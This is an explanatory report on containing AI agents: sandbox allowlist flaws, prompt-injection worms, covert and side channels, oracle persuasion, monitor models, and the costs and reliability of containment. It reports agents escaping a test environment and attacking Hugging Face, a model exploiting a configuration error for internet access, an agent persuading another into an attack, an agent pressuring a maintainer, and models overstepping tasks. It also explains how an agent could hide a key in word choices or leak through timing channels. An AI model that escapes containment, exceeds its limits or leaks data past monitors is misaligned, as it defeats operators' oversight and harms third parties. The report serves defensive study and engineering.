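Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, had a flaw of this kind. The product has to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address was on its allowlist. An outsider reported that Claude could send a user's files through that address to someone else's Anthropic account. The sandbox had worked as designed. In May 2026 Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations. Approving a destination gives the agent every function it can reach there, and each of those functions becomes part of the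 attack surface.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that forwards a request to Anthropic's servers only if the request carries a token issued to that machine. The servers could not make this check themselves, because requests from Cowork look the same as those from any other customer's program. Logs would not have helped much either, since, as the company notes, they show only a successful, authorised request after such a leak.

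Willison (2026) describes a comparable flaw, since fixed, in a web application, where an approved site offered a function the developers had not meant to allow. In both cases, the problem was that somebody had approved a name without knowing everything it gave access to, not that the sandbox was weak.

An operator can instead approve particular functions, such as downloads from one account, and reject everything else. Someone then has to study each service and keep studying it, because the owner of a remote service can change it after the operator approves it. Passwords can stay outside the sandbox, as they do in SideKernel. In a product that Willison describes, a proxy adds the real key only to requests to one named destination, though the agent can still misuse whatever the key permits there.

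Another approach is to let an agent communicate externally only if it has no access to sensitive data or never reads input that could hijack it. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and external communication. An agent that can read and send email has all three. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) recommends splitting a task so that each part lacks at least one of them.

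For example, the shop could have one agent read customers' messages without access to any records, and a second agent look up orders without seeing the messages. The first agent must still pass on what the customer wants. Anthropic suggests passing structured facts between agents instead of raw text, so the first agent might send only an order number and one of eight types of complaint. The company also warns that the second agent may trust a report from another agent more than it would trust the original message, which would make matters worse if an outsider had hijacked the first agent.

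### Services that sandboxes share

Two sandboxes can also affect each other without either contacting the outside world. A laboratory that runs thousands of agents usually keeps a shared cache of software packages, so it downloads each package only once. If agents can write to the cache as well as read from it, one agent can leave text there for another.

Green reports that agents at OpenAI did this in 2026, and that the messages changed what the recipients did. One agent had judged an attack unethical but joined in after another told it to go ahead. He argues that this supplies both parts of a worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine. The parts are a text that hijacks an agent and an agent that passes the text on. The same thing could happen in public among people's personal assistants, with email or shared documents in place of the cache. Every assistant might stay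 inside its sandbox, using only the channels its owner had approved. *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes the email version, in which a hijacked assistant forwards the hostile text to all its owner's contacts.

Whether such a worm spreads depends on how many new assistants each hijacked assistant hijacks. If each sends the text to 50 others and 5% of them obey, each hijacked assistant produces 2.5 more, and the worm spreads. If only 1% obey, each produces 0.5, and the worm dies out. Anthropic reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a prompt injection benchmark, and that between 5 and 6% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. At 0.1%, each hijacked assistant would have to reach more than a thousand others to keep the worm going. But a benchmark may understate the danger, because Green presents evidence that agents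 trust messages from other agents too readily.

Green writes that nobody has yet seen such a worm in the wild, although OpenAI has published evidence that models will pass on self-replicating instructions. His prediction that one will eventually infect personal assistants is a plausible judgement, and a stronger sandbox around each assistant would do little to prevent it.

The operator can also restrict the shared service itself. Nesbitt reports that Homebrew is splitting installation into two phases. The first has network access and can write to the caches, while the second runs offline and can only read them. If a laboratory did the same for its agents, code running in the second phase could no longer leave messages in the cache. A narrow channel would remain if agents could choose which packages to fetch, since a package already in the cache arrives faster.

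An agent's saved memory is a similar channel between its runs. Anthropic points out that hostile instructions stored there load again each time the agent starts, so resetting the sandbox achieves little unless the operator also resets or checks the memory.

### Timing, caches and power

Any running program takes time, occupies memory and uses power, and other programs or devices may be able to measure these. A contained program that deliberately varies one of them to send a message is using Lampson's covert channel. If an ordinary program accidentally reveals a secret this way, security researchers call the path a side channel. An AI system could use covert channels to send data and side channels to learn other programs' secrets.

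The processor's cache is a common example. It is a small memory that holds recently used data, which programs can read faster than data in main memory. When two sandboxes share a processor, activity in one affects which data is in the cache, and so how long reads take in the other. A program in the second sandbox can time its own reads to infer something about activity in the first. The kernel's permission checks don't prevent this, because no program has made a forbidden request.

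Power is a similar channel, and even a separate machine with no network has it. A heavy calculation draws more power and produces more heat than a light one, so anyone who can read a suitable meter or temperature sensor can tell the two apart.

All of these channels need a receiver in the right place. If the shop runs its agent on a dedicated machine in a locked room, probably nobody is measuring the processor's cache or temperature. The risk is greater on a rented cloud server, where the neighbouring program may belong to a stranger. The operator can give each sandbox its own processor cores, clear the caches whenever the processor switches between sandboxes, or withhold precise clocks. These measures help only if the hardware separates or clears everything that matters. Proofs of isolation have to make the same assumption.

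### How much a channel can carry

Lampson proposed limiting the rate of a leak when the operator can't stop it altogether. The relevant measure is channel capacity, which Claude Shannon defined in 1948 as the highest rate at which a channel can carry information with as few errors as the sender likes, using the best possible code. For a channel that carries n signals a second, each a 0 or a 1, and turns each into the other with probability e, the capacity in bits per second is

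C = n × (1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e).

H(e) is the information that noise destroys in each signal. It is 0 when there are no errors, so each signal carries a full bit, and 1 when half the signals are wrong, so the receiver learns nothing from them.

Suppose an agent sends ten bits per second by varying its load on a shared processor, and the receiver misreads 11% of them. The binary entropy H(0.11) is about 0.5, so the channel's capacity is about 5 bits per second instead of 10. An operator can therefore slow a covert channel by adding noise, but would need overwhelming noise to close it.

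A channel that leaks 1 bit per second would leak a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four minutes. A terabyte of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is 8 trillion bits and would take about 250,000 years.

| Capacity | Time to send a 256-bit key | Time to send a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per hour | 11 days | 900 million years |
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
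| 1,000 bits per second | A quarter of a second | 250 years |
| 1 million bits per second | Under a millisecond | 3 months |
| 1 billion bits per second | Under a millisecond | 2 hours |

Limiting the rate thus protects model weights very well but keys poorly, so it is better to keep keys out of the sandbox. The limit also has to cover all the sandboxes together, because a thousand of them, each leaking a different part of the weights at 1 bit per second, would leak the full weights in 250 years instead of 250,000.

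An operator who suppresses every hardware signal may still overlook that the agent can leak information through the text it is supposed to produce. If a report contains 256 places where either of two words would do equally well, the choice of words can encode a 256-bit key, and the report will look normal to readers.

Capacity also measures only how much information a channel can carry, not how much harm that information can do. A system could use a single bit to signal an accomplice to begin a prearranged attack.

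### The person who reads the answer

Even the most restrictive proposed systems have a human reader. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name "oracle" for a superintelligent system that can only answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined several ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

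The danger is that people act on the answers. If the shop's owner asks an oracle which payment company to use and follows its advice, the oracle has in effect chosen the company. The oracle might also use social engineering, which is deceiving or pressuring people into doing things. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on an agent that tried and failed to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting harmful code.

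A person reading 250 words a minute is a slow channel, taking in about 25 bits per second if each letter of English carries about one bit, as Shannon estimated. But a single sentence may persuade an employee to connect a cable, and then the capacity of the original channel no longer matters.

Restricting the oracle to yes or no makes persuasion much harder, but each answer still influences what the operator does next. Twenty answers can distinguish between about a million possible outcomes. If the oracle could foresee where each answer would lead, it could steer the operator towards a particular outcome. Resetting it after every question stops it from remembering a plan, though each fresh copy might arrive at the same plan independently.

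A later design tries to remove the oracle's incentive to influence its readers. A random device occasionally hides an answer before anyone sees it, and a program scores the hidden answer. Otherwise, people read the answer, but it earns no score. An oracle that tries only to maximize its score will therefore give the answer that would score best if nobody read it. This works only for questions whose answers a program can score, such as a forecast of next month's sales. It also depends on training having produced an oracle that pursues only its score, which is hard to establish.

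### Narrowing the output

The operator can cap the information in an answer by restricting its form. An answer that must be one of N options carries at most log₂ N bits, so a four-option question allows 2 bits, and leaking a 256-bit key takes at least 128 answers. The operator has to add up the bits across all questions, because 1,000 of these questions a day could leak more than seven keys. Resetting the system between questions does not prevent this if every copy can see the key and can tell from the question which part to send.

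A narrow format works for the agent that sorts complaints, but the agent that fixes bugs has to produce code. A patch of 8,000 characters, at 8 bits each, could in principle carry 64,000 bits. The real capacity is lower because the patch also has to work. A program on the host can reduce it further by deleting comments, standardising the spacing and renaming variables, none of which changes what the code does.

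Holding an output until a fixed time removes the information in its timing. If an answer can arrive at any of 16 distinguishable moments, its arrival time can carry up to 4 bits. If the host always releases it on the hour, this falls to zero unless the agent misses the deadline. The delay also gives the operator time to check the answer and prevents the agent from quickly adjusting its behaviour to the response. The shop can wait an hour for a finished patch, but the agent would be useless if it had to wait that long for every package.

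None of this shows that the patch itself is harmless. Tests can show that it behaves correctly on the inputs tried, but a hostile agent could write code that misbehaves only on other inputs. A proof can cover every input. The operator writes a specification, the agent supplies the code and a proof that the code satisfies it, and a small program checks each step of the proof. Finding a proof may be very difficult, but checking one is mechanical, so the checker can be far less capable than the agent.

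The specification still has to include everything the operator cares about. A patch might calculate totals correctly, as required, and also copy card numbers into a public file, unless another requirement forbids it. The agent can also hide a message in its choice of program, because many programs will satisfy any one specification.

When an output has no specification to check it against, somebody has to judge its content. Green compares a sandbox with open channels to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate, where security depends on inspecting whatever passes through. Agents produce far too much data for people to read, so he expects other models to inspect it. These "warden" models would have to be trustworthy and have at least a fraction of the capability of the models they guard. Green therefore considers sandboxing with a warden another version of the problem of building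 a trustworthy AI. He mentions that when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used a model to review transcripts of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the model often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically.

His objection is weaker where a fixed rule can do the checking. A proof checker doesn't need good judgement, and neither does a program that accepts only eight types of complaint. The objection applies fully to prose and ordinary code, which are most of what people want from agents. The shop could require a proof that its totals are correct, but it would need a person or a model to judge whether the new checkout page misleads customers.

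## What containment costs beyond computing time

Start-up times and slowdowns are the easiest costs of containment to measure, but they are often small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model to respond. The shop's owner is more likely to notice the week an engineer spends setting up the sandbox and the jobs the agent can no longer do. Apart from computing time, containment has five kinds of cost: engineering and upkeep, lost tasks, human attention, lost visibility into the sandbox, and delay.

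### Engineering and upkeep

Someone has to build the boundary and keep it working as the software around it changes. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) describes a three-month rollout at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. The engineers built separate versions for macOS and Linux because the two systems offer different mechanisms. On Windows, they run the Linux version inside Microsoft's Linux layer. On macOS, they judged virtual machines too slow to start and too heavy on memory, so they chose Apple's Seatbelt. Seatbelt has been officially obsolete since 2016, and they will have to replace it if Apple removes it.

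Cursor's engineers also had to adapt the agent to the sandbox. In tests, the agent kept retrying blocked commands without asking for wider permissions. The engineers rewrote the error messages to name the restriction responsible, and the agent then recovered much better.

More engineering doesn't always make a boundary more reliable. Anthropic found that the standard parts of its sandboxes, such as the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp, held up across its products, and that the flaws were in the code its own staff had written around them. An operator who writes a custom part therefore also has to pay for reviewing it.

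At a large laboratory, this work can occupy a sizeable part of the staff. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began a campaign in April 2026 that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. If the engineers stayed for two months on average, the campaign took about 25 engineer-years. Only part of that time went into sandboxes, since the campaign also covered, for example, staff access to customer data.

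### Tasks the system can no longer do

A boundary that blocks harmful actions usually blocks some useful ones. In Anthropic's chat product, Claude runs code in a temporary container on the company's servers. Anthropic describes the possible damage as minimal, but Claude can't reach the user's files there or keep a workspace between sessions. Prasakis acknowledges that SideKernel, the Mac sandbox that runs agents in a Linux microVM, can't test programs written for the Mac's own interface.

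Monitoring can also stop legitimate work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns customers that the safety checks on its Astra model may sometimes interrupt harmless tasks, including some not directly related to security. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a customer's program started through OpenAI's API stops.

A lost task costs the operator whatever they pay to get it done another way. Suppose the shop's agent can fix 95 of every 100 bugs with network access but only 80 without it. If an engineer charges $100 to fix each of the 15 bugs the agent can no longer fix, the network restriction costs the shop $1,500 per 100 bugs. The restriction costs nothing for the agent that sorts complaints, because that agent never needed the network. An operator can estimate the loss by giving the agent the same tasks with and without the sandbox, as Cursor's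 engineers did with an internal benchmark.

A more fine-grained restriction sometimes removes less functionality. Claude Cowork, for example, lets users share a folder in which Claude can change files but not delete them.

### Human attention

An operator who doesn't want to restrict an agent can have a person approve its actions instead. But this takes up the person's time. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of requests, and each approval took some time even when they barely read the request and so provided very little supervision.

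A firm boundary can save money here by making many of the approvals unnecessary. Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox in which Claude Code may read files and change those in the project folder, but has no network access by default. Within those limits the agent mostly works without asking, and permission requests fell by 84%. If a developer used to answer 100 requests a day at 10 seconds each, that would cut the time spent from about 17 minutes to under 3. At $60 an hour, this saves $14 a day, probably far more than the sandbox's computing time costs. Haugland reports that sandboxed agents at Cursor stopped 40% less often than others. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one is for requests and the other is for stops, and each company was measuring its own product.

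Fewer permission requests don't always mean less risk. Because the sandbox permits every change in the project folder, the user no longer gets a chance to stop the agent from overwriting a good file there. Reducing requests is safest when the operator can undo anything the sandbox allows, for instance by restoring the folder from a backup.

Approvals are also less useful when users can't judge what they're approving. Anthropic expected programmers to understand the commands Claude Code proposed, but it didn't expect the same of the office workers who use Cowork, so it gave Cowork a fixed boundary. A model can also approve actions in the user's place. Anthropic's classifier for this blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude oversteps its task. The company therefore recommends using it inside a sandbox rather than in place of one.

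Even a strong boundary requires some human attention. OpenAI's monitoring system for training and testing its most capable models alerts the safety, security and research teams to any likely breach of a critical boundary. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company therefore has to keep qualified people on call at all hours, however rare the alerts are.

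### Lost visibility

Isolating an agent can also prevent its operator from monitoring it. Many companies install endpoint detection software on their computers to look for suspicious activity in running programs and files. When Anthropic put Cowork in a virtual machine, its customers' security teams found that this software could no longer monitor what Claude was doing, because the whole virtual machine appeared on the host as one opaque process. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs of events inside the machine, but it concedes that reading a log afterwards is not the same as live monitoring.

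Users of small sandboxes may see even less. Prasakis tested five microVM sandboxes, including his own, for coding agents on a Mac, and only Docker's product showed which websites the agent had contacted. A developer using one of the others might not notice an agent sending files to a stranger through an approved site.

Operators can restore visibility by putting monitors inside the boundary or by recording what the agent does. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, though the share varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, a laboratory that spends $1 million on running models in sandboxes would spend about another $200,000 on monitoring them.

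Visibility can also conflict with ordinary reliability. Cowork originally ran the whole agent, including its runtime, inside the virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the product stopped working and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the runtime outside and left only code execution inside, so Claude can now respond even when the machine has crashed. Anthropic judges the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. That is plausible, but the runtime now runs on the user's computer outside any virtual machine, so a flaw in it matters more than before.

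### Delay

The largest delays on record followed a failure of containment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused the use of its most capable models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it intended to release. The company wrote on August 18 that its new security standards had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

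The largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. On September 1, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, and it said that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Later in September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training resumed on October 1. By then, OpenAI had barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environments its engineers built for this purpose. OpenAI was thus able to resume training partly by doing extra engineering work and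 giving up live internet access.

OpenAI hasn't said how much any of this cost. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), outside experts estimated that the computing time spent investigating the attack cost $4 million to $15 million. That estimate excludes the delays, which could have cost much more, since a frontier laboratory may lose customers if a competitor releases a better model first. But the delays cost less than two weeks of the company's whole output, because smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued.

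It is also unclear how much of the delay to attribute to containment. OpenAI was adding protections to a system already in use, which generally costs more than including them from the start. Ziv Karliner, who runs a company that sells security for AI agents, argues in SC Media that developers should treat security as part of the cost of deployment instead of an expense after a failure. He also acknowledges that we don't know what preventing the attack would have cost. OpenAI's experience therefore shows that weak containment can be very expensive, but gives little indication of what good containment costs.

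Containment can also delay work even when nothing has broken out of the laboratory's own systems. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026, after Claude models gained access to real computers from an outside evaluator's misconfigured environment. Some of its training environments were still awaiting human review at the end of August.

### Fixed costs and costs per run

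Designing and checking a boundary is mostly a fixed cost, which the operator pays once however often the agent runs. Approving actions, inspecting outputs and monitoring cost something on every run. If the fixed cost is F, the number of runs is N and each run adds a further cost c, then

cost per run = F / N + c.

Suppose a thorough outside audit of a sandbox, including repairs, costs $200,000. A laboratory that runs 10 million sandboxed tasks a year would pay 2 cents per run. A solo developer who runs 20 tasks a day for 250 working days a year, or 5,000 runs, would pay $40 per run. The developer could more easily afford to spend an afternoon checking the sandbox's settings, which would cost perhaps $400.

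| Check | Laboratory, per run | Single developer, per run |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon's review of the settings ($400 a year) | $0.00004 | $0.08 |
| Outside audit and repairs ($200,000 a year) | $0.02 | $40 |
| A person inspects every result ($1 each) | $1 | $1 |

The item in the last row costs the developer $5,000 a year and the laboratory $10 million. A laboratory therefore has good reason to spend heavily on the boundary and save on human inspection, while a developer has reason to do the opposite. By the same logic, Anthropic advises outside evaluators to have the model itself look for weaknesses in the sandbox before they start, ideally at length, because an evaluation may consist of hundreds or thousands of runs.

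The laboratory's advantage depends on the boundary staying the same. If researchers changed the environment often enough to need a new $200,000 audit every week, the audits would cost $10.4 million a year, or $1.04 per run. That is slightly more than having a person inspect every result. A laboratory can avoid this by keeping the boundary separate from the parts that researchers change, or by automating the checks. OpenAI says it is investing in the second approach, using its own models to test the boundaries continuously with simulated attacks.

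A single developer can also share the fixed cost with others. If 50,000 developers use the same audited sandbox, each one's share of the $200,000 is $4 a year. Publishing the code lets outsiders check a boundary that many people use, which is why Anthropic has released the code of Claude Code's sandbox. But an audit of the shared code can't show that a particular developer has approved the right folders and websites.

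### When people switch the sandbox off

Much of the burden of a sandbox falls on its user, who can often avoid it by working without one. To find out how common this is, Prasakis ran an online survey before he built SideKernel. Of the 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38%) were running them in a sandbox, 7 (10%) had stopped doing so, and 35 (51%) never had.

Prasakis found the respondents through his professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and student forums at Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in security. He treats the results as an informal signal and suspects that adoption in general is much lower, since people in security are more likely than most to use a sandbox. But the survey may also undercount sandbox users, because seven of the 35 people who said they had never used a sandbox also said that the one built into their agent was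 good enough. If those seven had it switched on, the share of users with no sandbox falls from 62% to 51%.

Of the 33 people who had used a sandbox, 8 complained about having to set up their tools and logins again, 8 about networking, and 7 about moving files in and out. Only 4 said it was slow. Six of the 7 who had given up said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. That is a tiny group, but it suggests that a sandbox developer may gain more users by making file sharing easier than by cutting milliseconds from the start-up time.

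Low use can outweigh the strength of a boundary. Let p be the probability that the sandbox fails when an agent tries to exceed its limits, and u the share of runs that take place inside it. If every attempt outside the sandbox succeeds, the overall probability that an attempt succeeds is

u × p + (1 − u).

Suppose a strict sandbox fails 1% of the time, but people use it for only 38% of runs. About 62% of attempts to cause harm will succeed, and making the sandbox perfect would hardly change that. With a more convenient sandbox that fails 5% of the time but that people use for 90% of runs, only 14.5% of attempts will succeed. These figures assume that attempts are equally likely inside and outside the sandbox. If people switch the sandbox off mainly for tasks that need wide access, the runs outside it will also be the ones that can do the most damage.

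Turning a sandbox on by default should help more people use one, since 21 of the 35 people who had never used one told Prasakis that they had never considered it. Zed, a code editor, now sandboxes its agent's command and web-fetching tools by default, which prevents the agent from writing outside the project folders or using the network. A default still has to be tolerable, or users will turn it off. SideKernel makes some concessions for this reason, such as automatically connecting network services that start inside the sandbox to the user's own computer. This saves users from setting up the connections by hand, but it also lets a hostile agent offer a harmful service there.

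An employer can go further and take the most dangerous choices away from users. NVIDIA recommends blocking access to critical files with no user override, allowing free work inside the project folder, and letting users approve other exceptions one at a time. But if the employer blocks a file that someone needs, they have to wait for an administrator to change the rule.

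## How reliable containment can be said to be

The comparison between the strict and convenient sandboxes assumed failure rates of 1% and 5%. Real sandboxes don't come with such figures. If a vendor told the shop's owner that its sandbox was "99.99% reliable", the owner would first have to find out what the vendor had counted.

A vendor that calls its sandbox 99.99% reliable may have counted time, runs or escape attempts. Cloud companies usually quote the share of the year in which a service is running, and 99.99% allows about 53 minutes of downtime. A sandbox could meet that standard without blocking anything. If the vendor counted runs, the figure means that 9,999 in 10,000 end without a breach. If it counted escape attempts, the figure means that the sandbox blocks 9,999 in 10,000. Only the count of attempts describes the sandbox itself, because the number of runs without a breach also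 depends on how often the agent tries to escape.

### Attempts and failures

The attempt rate, q, is the probability that the AI system tries to act outside its limits in one run. As before, the failure probability, p, is the probability that the containment fails when the system tries. The probability that a run ends in a breach is therefore q × p.

Suppose two companies each run an AI agent in a sandbox and have one breach per 10,000 runs. At the first, the agent attempts a breach in 1% of runs, and the sandbox fails to stop 1% of those attempts. At the second, the agent attempts a breach in 0.01% of runs, and the sandbox never stops it. If an outsider hijacks both agents so that they attempt a breach in every run, the first company will have a breach in 1% of its runs and the second in all of them.

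The attempt rate can change like this while the boundary stays the same, for instance when a developer releases a new model or the shop starts letting strangers write to its agent. In the Anthropic test with weakened sandboxes, the rate at which models exceeded their limits varied about fortyfold between models.

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, noted that a system can run indefinitely without a breach if nobody attacks it. They compared this with a nuclear reactor's protection system, which engineers can judge by the probability that it fails when needed. Otherwise, a bad protection system would look good in a reactor that rarely has trouble.

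An operator can partly separate p from q by logging the requests that the boundary refuses. A log of 500 refused attempts, with nothing getting through, gives some evidence about p, while an empty log shows only that q is low. Even a long log can mislead, because most refused requests may be simple errors, such as a misread folder name, and a sandbox that stops those may still fail against a skilled attempt. The operator may also have missed a breach.

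### What happens over many attempts

If the containment fails with probability p on each attempt, it holds with probability 1 − p. It holds through n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 attempts, a single attempt poses little risk. Over 100,000 attempts, however, the probability of at least one failure is 63%.

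| Failure probability per attempt | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 ("99.99% reliable") | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.99% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

The laboratory that runs 10 million sandboxed tasks a year would see 100,000 attempts if its agents made one in 1% of runs. To keep its yearly risk of a breach to 1%, it would need a boundary that fails only once in 10 million attempts. At the same rate of attempts, the single developer with 5,000 runs a year would see about 50, and with p at 1 in 100,000, the developer's yearly risk would be about 0.05%. A sandbox that is good enough for the developer can therefore be inadequate for the laboratory.

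### Layers that fail together

Adding a second layer may be an easy way to get a very small p. Suppose the shop puts its agent in a sandbox and adds a network filter, each of which fails 1% of the time, and an attempt does harm only if it gets past both. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in 0.01 × 0.01 of attempts, or 1 in 10,000, which would justify the vendor's 99.99%.

Containment layers seldom fail independently. A common-cause failure is one fault or event that defeats several layers at once. If each of two layers fails in 1% of attempts, and a tenth of each layer's failures have a common cause, then common causes defeat both layers in 0.1% of attempts. Each layer also fails separately in 0.9% of attempts, and these separate failures coincide in 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.0081%, of attempts. The total is 0.1081%, or about 1 in 900, roughly eleven times the 0.01% expected if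 the layers failed independently.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

A third layer hardly helps once common causes account for most of the risk. The shop would gain more by reducing what its two layers have in common. Halving the share of failures that come from common causes, from 10% to 5%, lowers the risk to about 1 in 1,700, while adding a third layer lowers it only to 1 in 1,000.

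For most sandboxes, the host's kernel is the largest shared part. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that in October 2026 researchers disclosed a fault that let a program in a virtual machine take over the host. The fault was in a part of the Linux kernel outside the KVM hypervisor. On such a host, the kernel also enforces the seccomp filter around the virtual machine monitor, so anyone who controls the kernel can bypass the filter.

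Buying different hardware doesn't necessarily help either. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* (July 2026) describes a fault that affected both Intel and AMD hosts, because they ran the same hypervisor code. People can also be a common cause of failure. If one engineer writes the settings for both layers and wrongly believes a website is harmless, both layers will let the agent reach it.

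An attacker's skill can make two layers tend to fail together even if they share no code. Suppose 2% of attempts come from a very capable agent, which gets past each layer half the time, and the other attempts always fail. Each layer then fails in 1% of attempts, as before. But the capable agent gets past both layers a quarter of the time, so both fail in 0.5% of all attempts, or 1 in 200. An attempt that has defeated the first layer probably came from the capable agent, so it is far more likely than average to defeat the second.

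Littlewood and colleagues call independence of failures "anyway unattainable" for different versions of a program, even when separate teams write them. They add that forcing the teams to work in different ways can in principle do better than independence, if one version tends to be strong where another is weak. This favours building a sandbox from layers that work in different ways, such as a virtual machine on a computer with no network card.

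### Software does not wear out

Software normally does the same thing every time it gets the same input in the same state, but all these calculations treat sandbox failure as a matter of chance. If a certain sequence of system calls triggers a fault in the kernel, an agent that knows the sequence will escape on every attempt, even if agents that never found it have failed a million times.

A defender of p can reply that the probability describes the operator's ignorance. The operator doesn't know whether the fault exists or whether the agent will find it, and can reasonably assign a probability to each. Littlewood and colleagues take this view, and point out that the attacker, who knows different things, would assign different probabilities.

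But the calculation has to account for this ignorance correctly. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the boundary has a fault of the one kind that its agents try to use. If every attempt is identical, they will all succeed if the fault exists and all fail if it doesn't. Any breaches will therefore come in a cluster, and the chance of at least one in 100,000 attempts is still 1 in 100,000, far below 63%. The formula is right only when each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Copies of one model that work on similar tasks probably fall somewhere between these two cases, because they try many of the same ideas.

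An adversary also chooses its inputs. Engineers can estimate how often a program will fail in ordinary use by testing it on a sample of the inputs it will normally receive. Littlewood and colleagues argue that inputs follow no fixed pattern under attack, since an attacker abandons approaches that have failed and invents ones nobody had imagined.

### Reliability as a price

They propose to replace time with effort, which could include money, hours, skill and equipment. If E is the effort that the next breach takes, the security of a system is the function

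R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system withstands an attack on which somebody spends effort e. An operator would then ask how much it costs to break a sandbox, instead of how often the sandbox fails.

The simplest version assumes that each further dollar of effort has the same chance of success as the last. If a break-in costs m dollars on average, then R(e) = exp(−e/m). Suppose m is $100,000 and the operator's compute limit lets an agent spend $10 on each attempt. An attempt then succeeds about 0.01% of the time, so the sandbox is "99.99% reliable" against that agent. If the average cost of a break-in falls to $1,000 while the sandbox stays the same, a $10 attempt succeeds about 1% of the time.

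Littlewood and colleagues doubted that real attacks would follow this simple rule. Attackers who try their best ideas first should get less from each further dollar, while attackers who learn as they go should get more. The two tendencies might cancel out, but the researchers thought only experiments could settle this. They also left open whether many small attacks are as dangerous as one large one, and whether unlimited effort would always succeed. They concluded that no existing theory could give a figure for a particular system.

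Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed using a market to estimate the cost to break a system, which he defined as the lowest expected cost, for anyone, of discovering and exploiting a vulnerability in it. If somebody sells a working exploit for $20,000, that cost is at most $20,000. If a developer publicly offers $20,000 for any exploit, fixes everything people report, and the reports then stop, the cost is probably at least $20,000. Schechter suggested raising the reward gradually so that the developer doesn't overpay for faults that are easy to find.

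If the price of breaking a boundary is known, it can be compared with the value of what the boundary protects. Schechter reasons that a system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, unless the thief can use the same break-in ten times or more. This exception is important for AI sandboxes because a laboratory may run thousands of identical ones. An exploit that costs $100,000 to find costs only $10 per sandbox if it works in 10,000 of them.

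### What bounties and exploit prices measure

Several companies now publish such prices. Google (2024) offers $250,000 for a full escape from a virtual machine through an unknown fault in KVM, and smaller sums for partial results, down to $10,000 for limited read access to the host's memory. According to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026), the company paid the full amount in July 2026. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* reports that Vercel, a cloud company, paid $50,000 for the fault disclosed in October.

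Contests can put a price on a single layer of containment. Under its published rules, the Zero Day Initiative's 2026 hacking contest offers $75,000 for taking over the part of Chrome that displays web pages, and $175,000 in total for also escaping Chrome's sandbox. The organisers therefore value escaping the sandbox at roughly $100,000.

These figures are a rough guide at best. Google and Vercel paid amounts that differ fivefold for the same kind of result, and Cybernews quotes an engineer who claims, without evidence, that the underground market would pay $1 million. Each reward also has limits, and Dark Reading's *Google opens 250k bug bounty contest for VM hypervisor* notes that Google's offer excludes faults in monitors such as QEMU. An attacker can use whichever part is cheapest to break, so getting through the boundary may cost much less than a KVM fault.

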